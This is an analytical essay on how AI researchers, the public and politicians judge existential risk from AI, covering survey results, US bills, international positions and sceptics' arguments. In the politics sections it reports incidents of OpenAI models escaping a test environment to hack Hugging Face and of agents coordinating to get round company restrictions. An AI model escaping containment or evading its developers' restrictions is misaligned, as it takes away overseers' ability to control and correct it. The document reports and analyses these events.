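O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3.4 percent as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. Their point about priorities is fair, but the exact figure depends on how they categorised the answers. They counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk and "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as disempowerment, although a permanent loss of human control would be existential too. Together, the last three categories in the table cover between 4.0 percent of answers, if they overlapped completely, and 8.4 percent, if they did not overlap at all. Some answers about alignment surely concerned harms short of catastrophe, so the true share of existential worries is probably below 8.4 percent. Even at 8.4 percent, more than nine in ten researchers would be most worried about something else.

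Researchers' concerns vary with what they expect AI to become. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI, which the survey did not define, was inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. About 5 percent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was a concern for 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

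### Why the results do not contradict each other

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers all estimate a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI, and all think AI is almost certain to spread misinformation and put people out of work. When asked for their greatest worry, 966 name one of these likelier and nearer harms, and 34 name extinction. From this group, Grace and colleagues would report a median of 5 percent, and O'Donovan and colleagues would report that 3.4 percent put existential risk first.

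Suppose instead that the 34 are certain of extinction and the other 966 think it impossible. The share who put it first is still 3.4 percent, but the median probability is zero. So we can infer very little from the University College London result about how likely most researchers think extinction is. Similarly, we can't infer from a median of 5 percent whether they ever think about it.

The 2023 survey offers some direct evidence that the same group can give extinction a median probability of 5 or 10 percent and still rank other problems above it. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals becoming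 powerful and reducing people's role in decisions ranked tenth.

A sceptic might reply that nobody who believed the 5 percent figure would answer like this. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, which should worry them more than hype. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that the 5 percent is a settled conviction. Only about 10 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, so many of the rest were probably guessing quickly. But people's worries rarely follow this kind of arithmetic. Someone may name a harm they see every week, or one they could help to prevent, without thinking the larger danger is negligible.

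### The quarrel over method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused an invitation to take the 2023 survey. He objected that many of its questions took the perspective of people who fear existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that the survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk, treated researchers as if their expertise let them foresee the future, and asked for probabilities in a way that left no room for other ideas of what matters.

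Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known the survey would ask about extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few sceptics can have given up in disgust halfway. People who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans still gave a median of 5 percent. That result is hard to attribute to campaigners filling in the survey in large numbers.

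This is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the figure, but a weaker one to Dietterich's objection, because excluding enthusiasts from the sample does not account for the people who refused to take part. A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10 percent of non-respondents might have stayed away for reasons connected with their opinions. Grace thinks this unlikely, and says it would make little difference even if it were true. In the survey, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If one group of non-respondents would all have given less than 5 percent, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the median would fall below 5 percent once that group made up roughly one in six non-respondents. That is more than the poll suggested, but the poll was far too small to rule it out. Even then, a large minority of the field would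 give 5 percent or more.

Critics also point out that people are bad at small probabilities, and someone who writes 5 percent may mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that a person who meant one in a million and felt they had to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, but it doesn't make the numbers good forecasts. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but they gave the same odds for every *occupation* only by 2116, though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues accept that such inconsistencies are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They present the answers as educated guesses, and as evidence that concern about extinction is common among researchers and not confined to a few famous names. The survey supports the claim that concern is common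 much better than it supports any particular number.

The London survey also has problems, several of which Grace lists. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed came from about 4 percent of the people invited. They did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. AI Impacts also calls their choice of whom to survey opaque, which seems unfair as a criticism of the 2026 paper, where the selection is explained in detail.

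It is also unclear which disaster the 2023 respondents had in mind. Grace acknowledges that we don't know how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction rather than permanent disempowerment, and that the share may be low. Some respondents wrote in other risks, and in conversation AI researchers seem to worry more about outcomes short of extinction. The survey therefore doesn't support headlines saying that researchers see a 5 percent chance of everybody dying.

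### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Neither of these surveys shows why some researchers worry and others don't. Field looked for reasons in a much smaller survey, run between mid-2024 and early 2025. About 1,090 people received it by email, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

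Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six of the statements bear closely on existential risk.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
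| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool without goals were more likely to think that people could always switch it off and that others exaggerated the danger. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Those who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge were more likely to want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Field calls these outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

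The names are useful, but they suggest a sharper division than the evidence supports. Field found correlations between pairs of beliefs, which would also appear if researchers were spread evenly between two extremes. Many researchers hold a mixture of views. Since 43 percent thought catastrophic risks overstated and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a person can think that the warnings are exaggerated and still want competent people to work on the problem.

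### Does ignorance explain the doubt?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew several technical terms from AI safety, and found that many hardly knew them. Sixty-three percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that just 21 percent had "heard of" the idea, when that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent or so knew a little about it, and an unknown number of the remaining 63 percent had heard of it.

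People who knew more about AI safety research tended to be more concerned about the risks. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

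That may be true of some people, but the correlation does not establish it. A machine learning engineer might hear a colleague talk about rogue AI, find it silly and therefore never read a paper on the subject. The engineer would score low on both familiarity and concern, but because doubt led to ignorance. A student frightened by the same conversation might spend the next year reading about alignment and score high on both. Field's survey would record the same results for these two people if reading had changed their minds.

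The way Field recruited the sample adds to the difficulty. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. They know the vocabulary from their work, and most people who choose that work were presumably worried already. There were probably only seven of them, since every average in the table for this group is a whole number of sevenths. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, removing them would raise the share of informed people who trusted the off switch from 15 percent to a little over 20 percent. That is still well below 41 percent, but it represents about four people out of fewer than twenty, and chance could just about explain the gap.

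The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Respondents could also hold the idea without knowing the term. Half of them expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most were unfamiliar with the name. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A sceptic could use that to argue that ignorance of how AI works causes fear, but the inference would be as weak as Field's. A small reading experiment in the survey produced no clear change in respondents' views.

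The 2023 survey shows a similar link in a much larger sample. People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, against 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are concerned. In one of their tables, 71 percent of the people who had thought most gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, but in another the same group's median is 5 percent. The two figures cannot both be right, so the 71 percent is best not used.

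### Researchers, the public and safety leaders

AI researchers differ from the public mainly in how much good they expect from AI. In the London survey, 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues compare this with 57 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers, but 36 percent of the public, thought AI could not improve people's lives. The two groups had much closer views on AI's harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. Small differences between the groups mean little, because the researchers were sampled globally and the public only in Britain.

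Bao and colleagues compared the views of 2,352 AI scientists with those of the public on AI's risks and benefits. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the study, 41 percent of the scientists were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. Another 21 percent of scientists and 4 percent of the public were positive. The study classed 10 percent of scientists and 25 percent of the public as "sceptical", but the term refers to their attitude to AI, not to doubt about extinction. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and also found them more optimistic than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation. Enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone takes its dangers seriously.

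People who work professionally on existential risk estimate it to be far higher than other researchers do. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers, and their median estimate of the risk was 25 percent, five times the usual figure from 2023. They have probably thought harder about the question than most researchers who publish at conferences. But people seldom make a career of preventing a disaster they consider negligible, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. When someone quotes "experts" on existential risk, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these groups they mean.

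### How old the evidence is

The 5 percent figure comes from answers given in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the London survey is from the summer of 2024. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI has already solved several such problems. Their views on AI's abilities have presumably changed a great deal since then.

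Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, AI researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but their estimates of the risk did not rise. The date by which they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, the same as in 2016, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent.

Results from a newer round of the same survey would help, but they do not seem to have been published. Grace's team ran that round in 2024, and AI Impacts promised the results soon in a reply to critics dated 31 October 2025.

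Some researchers have become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has worked on the problem for years, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Broader evidence comes from *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35 percent of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. The two surveys used different samples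 and questions, so the gap between their results does not measure how far opinion has moved, and researchers may want to slow down for reasons other than extinction.

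## What politicians and officials believe

Governments would have to enforce most proposals for slowing AI down, yet there is much less evidence about politicians' beliefs than about those of the public or AI researchers. Few legislators answer surveys. Politicians make many public statements about AI, but these are hard to interpret because politicians also have to consider their party, donors and voters. For example, a senator may call AI a threat to humanity out of personal fear or because voters are afraid of it.

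### Surveys of officials

The most detailed survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covered 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, within about six months of ChatGPT's release. Support for regulation rose between the two waves and differed by party. Many officials answered "don't know", most felt ill-informed about AI, and decisions about it seemed remote from their work. The results are better evidence of willingness to regulate than of belief that AI could cause extinction, since an official may want rules on AI because of surveillance or lost jobs.

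YouGov polled British Members of Parliament for Appraise, a network concerned with AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI, while only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Surveys of AI researchers show that people can be optimistic about AI and still worry about extinction. No pollster seems to have published a later survey of British or other European legislators on the subject, so what follows relies mainly on what politicians have said and done in public.

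### The Trump administration's case against safety regulation

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him telling world leaders that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes this line with warm approval. In a recording on Dailymotion, Vance says that those who demand regulation most aggressively are very often firms that already have an advantage in the market.

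These arguments concern the cost of regulation and the motives behind it, so someone could accept them all and still think AI might kill everyone.

In 2026 the administration began to restrict some powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper, after companies developed models that could find security flaws very quickly. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. According to R&D World, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had called to argue that the order's 90-day review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (2026) reports that the administration also blocked two Anthropic models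 in June, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and restored access several weeks later.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June order and a national security memorandum that followed it as signs of a more cautious stance. But officials can be cautious about AI without believing in existential risk. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order was on its face a cybersecurity measure. An official can block a model because criminals might use it to hack into banks, without thinking the model might act on its own.

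An incident in July came closer to loss of control. Two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. Even so, the testing framework that the White House discussed with AI companies on 4 August was voluntary and dealt with cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

Trump's statements became more dismissive after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. On 13 September he said there would be "more good than bad" from AI and denied downplaying concerns about it. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) and Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*.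 A week later he told reporters that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

Trump does not seem to doubt that AI will be powerful. At the United Nations on 22 September, he promised to call it "superintelligence", because "artificial" "makes it sound fake", and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That slogan resembles the first step of the argument for existential risk, that AI may come to surpass people. But it also assumes that the winner will control what it has built, which people worried about existential risk dispute. A slogan is weak evidence of a considered view, and Trump may mean no more by "superintelligence" than other people mean by AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence",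 so American officials may soon use one word for both ordinary software and the machines that some members of Congress want to ban.

Vance's position has become more mixed. On 14 September he said the administration was "concerned" and that there were "obviously risks", but that it felt "weird" to have AI companies begging for regulation, which seemed a bit like a "Trojan horse".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

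The most far-reaching response in Congress came from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon's post, and released the text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

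Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define the systems they would prohibit in two ways. One definition covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". A system would need to meet only one of them. The bill would also

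- pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department has set safety rules;
- require companies to submit plans before development and to get approval before releasing a system to the public;
- ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions;
- punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty"; and
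- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The second definition is close to what most writers mean by existential risk from AI, while the first is much broader. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" usually refers to AI beyond human level, whereas the bill would also ban AI that only matches human level. The magazine Reason argued in a November headline that the ban would "criminalize today's AI". Someone could therefore support or oppose the bill whether or not they believe machines could take over. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

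The sponsors rely more on recent incidents than on philosophical argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. Sanders warned reporters of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and of harm to democracy and the financial system. Most of these disasters would fall far short of extinction, so his case doesn't depend on AI causing extinction.

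The bill has not become law. Reason reported in November that Casar's priorities for the next Congress included a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban.

### Believers and doubters in both parties

Other Democrats have used strong language without supporting a ban. Axios reports that after Coxon's post, Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of racing blindly to be the first with a "death machine", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed a push for a bipartisan "kill switch" law. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted to slow development. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" and require testing. Of these four, only Murphy clearly alluded to mass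 death. Jeffries and Van Hollen spoke more vaguely of protecting people and preventing "grave harm".

Republican Senator Ted Cruz is one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China at AI, but he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Another Republican senator, Josh Hawley, had gone further a year earlier, in September 2025, when he and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up government testing of advanced systems for dangers including loss of control.

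Some Democrats have doubts too. In an August 2024 letter about a proposed AI safety law in California, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks at the expense of demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Each party is more divided than the administration's opposition to regulation and the Democrats' recent warnings suggest.

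### Britain, the European Union and China

The British government treats superintelligence as an open possibility. In a written answer of 17 December 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra noted "considerable debate and uncertainty" about it but said the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously".

By July 2026, more than 125 British legislators had backed a campaign to have the government recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune. ControlAI, the non-profit behind the campaign, had briefed many legislators in person. The supporters come from both Houses of Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and make up fewer than one in ten of their members. They include a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne of Ladyton, according to California Insider. Alex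 Sobel, a Labour MP, has also introduced a bill written by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence. Bills of this kind, which individual members introduce without government backing, very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The emphasis had changed by the Paris summit, where she said AI "has to be safe" but also promised to cut red tape (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). She did not withdraw her earlier warning in those remarks, but European leaders were by then also worried about falling behind. "We're in the race," said the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The NATO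 commander Pierre Vandier gave a clearer warning at the time, saying that without ways to control AI "we will lose control of everything".

Chinese leaders speak about keeping AI under control more readily than Trump does. China signed the Paris summit's declaration calling for safe and trustworthy AI, but the United States did not. During a state visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should remain "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The phrase implies that loss of control should be prevented, but it commits China to very little, and China has continued to expand AI through state-supported companies.

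China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It is unclear how firm the agreement is, because Mills describes only a promise to keep talking and to discuss such a channel, and quotes the American trade representative as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

### Reasons for doubt, and reasons for not acting

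American officials' most insistent reason for rejecting limits on AI is rivalry with China. The strongest version of the argument is that if one country stops alone, the danger remains because its rival carries on, and the country that stopped loses the chance to use a lead to take more care.

This is an argument against acting alone, and someone who greatly fears AI can accept it. Suppose an official thinks that superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control no matter who builds it, and that Chinese dominance would also be a disaster. If only America pauses, the 10 percent risk remains and China takes the lead. If both countries pause and can check on each other, both dangers shrink. This official would oppose a pause by America alone but work hard for a treaty. A colleague who thought the risk of losing control was zero would see no safety reason for either a pause or a treaty.

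An official's attitude to a verifiable agreement is therefore better evidence than talk of a race of whether they fear losing control of AI. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, "urgently" wants an agreement with inspections and safety standards. Trump told the United Nations that attempts at international control were a "globalist scheme", and said around the time of the summit that regulation of advanced AI would stay "exactly where it is". He may not believe that people could lose control of AI, but he might instead doubt that China would keep its word. Sanders and Casar's bill would start the American pause without waiting for other countries, so someone who shares their fears could still reject it.

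Economic growth is a reason to accept some risk, but whether it is reason enough depends on the size of the risk, which Vance did not estimate in the passages quoted above. Not everyone agrees that rules harm competitiveness. In a letter quoted by Fortune, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, argued that the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach" was itself putting American competitiveness at risk and that companies needed clear rules.

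Vance's suspicion of the companies has some basis. Sam Altman welcomed federal safety requirements in September 2026, after saying in Paris that Europe did not need to regulate more. But companies have also lobbied against rules, and the telephone calls in May are the best documented case here of industry pressure changing what the administration did. A company may profit from a rule that is also necessary, so its motives can't establish whether the danger is real.

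Few officials say openly that they have more urgent business. Lofgren came close by asking for present harms to be addressed first. The local officials in Hatz and colleagues' study, who saw decisions about AI as remote, may have had more urgent business too, without having any view on extinction.

### What a politician's silence shows

Most legislators have said little or nothing about the risk of extinction from AI. Some may not believe the risk is real, some may never have thought about it, and others may believe it is real but fear ridicule or angering a donor.

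Some evidence suggests that many politicians haven't thought about existential risk from AI. In 2023, under a quarter of British MPs felt they understood AI's implications. Senator Bernie Sanders said in March 2026 that Congress was "way behind" in understanding AI, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, claims that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence". Sanders and Miotti both have an interest in saying this, since it implies that silent lawmakers lack information and have not rejected the argument.

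The reaction to Coxon's post is rough evidence that members of Congress had given AI risk little attention, more than that they had considered it and rejected it. Axios reported that within about a day and a half "countless members of Congress" were calling for new rules. The post made an insider's accusation and presented no new technical result, so it gave a legislator who had examined the argument and found it wrong little reason to reconsider. However, several of the members Axios named, including Sanders and Lieu, had already been campaigning on the issue, and politicians risk little by demanding action while voters are paying attention. Cruz's statement is more informative because it fit poorly with Cruz's usual emphasis on beating China.

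An anonymous poll could distinguish between these explanations if it let legislators say either how likely they thought extinction was or that they had never considered it, but nobody seems to have published one.

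## The view that AI will advance too slowly or too narrowly to threaten humanity

Few politicians who resist limits on AI have given a technical reason to doubt that it could threaten humanity, but scientists have offered two. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell have argued that current methods lack something general intelligence needs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, but think its effects will take decades to spread, which would give people time to adapt.

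### The missing ingredient

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly by predicting text. Mitchell, a computer scientist, explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that in each round of training the model receives a passage with the last word missing and has to predict that word. Critics disagree about what a system trained this way would lack.

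LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI because it leaves out experience of the physical world. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his comparison between a large model's training text and what a child sees. The model is trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. At three bytes per token, that is close to 100 terabytes, or nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in a little over 100 terabytes. In LeCun's view, text captures only a narrow and abstract part of what people know, so a system trained only on text will have poor intuitions about physics, cause and space.

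The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than it seems to. People born blind receive almost none of this visual data and are no less intelligent for it. The conclusion also applies only to text, while the leading models now learn from images too, and by practising tasks that a computer can mark. LeCun does not think human-level AI is impossible. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reported that he was raising $1 billion for an alternative approach, which gives him a financial interest in the current one failing. If his company succeeds, it will have supplied the missing ingredient. His lack of worry about extinction, which Forlini (2026) describes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, must therefore rest on something else. It seems to come mostly from confidence that people can design safe systems.

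Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar, game-like environments, and 99 percent with specially adapted software. It did so partly by writing itself compact symbolic notes on how each environment worked. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He may be right, but the result weakens the case for expecting progress to stall, because OpenAI seems to have supplied some of what he said was missing. Marcus says, however, that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

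In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell warned against treating progress on narrow tasks as a first step towards general intelligence. She repeated an old joke that this is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The warning is sound, but it doesn't help us identify in advance which successes are narrow. A system also needn't be good at everything to be dangerous. One that couldn't fold laundry might still do enormous harm if it far surpassed people at hacking and AI research.

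### Predictions that failed and claims that survive

Results in mathematics and computer science have made many specific claims about what language models cannot do out of date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Two years earlier, Patel was asking Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including a method for computing the Fourier transform, one of the most widely used operations in computing, that is faster in principle.

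In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026) called this "genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work closely for months, and argued that AGI would not have needed such guidance. Claude's need for guidance is a good reason to think that AGI had not arrived, but it gives little reason to think that AGI is far away.

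Professional forecasters have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model matched that score soon after the survey closed, though by solving only five problems. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and one model had already reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

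In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics of playing a "shell game". He writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize problems. Now that these things have happened, he complains, sceptics name a new test each time AI passes the last. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already offered an innocent explanation, comparing AI research to climbing a mountain with many false summits. A test that seemed to measure general intelligence turns out, once a machine passes it, to measure something narrower. That is often true, but anyone who uses this defence should be able to name a result that would change their mind.

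The best evidence that a real limit remains comes from testing AI agents on research that no computer can mark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect failures in a certain type of neural network. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of credit for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

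The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They came up with ideas much like the human researchers' own but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

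Two papers are a tiny sample, and the markers knew they were marking AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports the view that software with tighter controls on the agents would have solved some of the problems. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since.

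Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also cite a broader analysis that found AI's ability to direct its own research was doubling every three months and already exceeded that of human experts. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI found its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 percent of one group of complex coding tasks.

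The claim that language models cannot discover anything new is therefore wrong. Some evidence still supports the narrower claim that they are bad at judging what is worth doing when their answers are not scored, though the next few models could disprove that too.

### Four processes at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would survive even if AI had no missing ingredient. They set it out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they accept that AI's capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. They don't mean by "normal" that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. They mean that it will change society in the way those technologies did, through four processes:

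1. **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products and applications.
3. **Adoption:** a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
4. **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, while firms, laws and habits change to suit it.

Rapid invention does not necessarily speed up the work of turning inventions into useful products to the same degree, and that work is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many cars on the road until they had shown the previous version was safe. Much of the knowledge a system would need in a workplace is also not written down, so developers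 have to learn it one industry, or even one firm, at a time.

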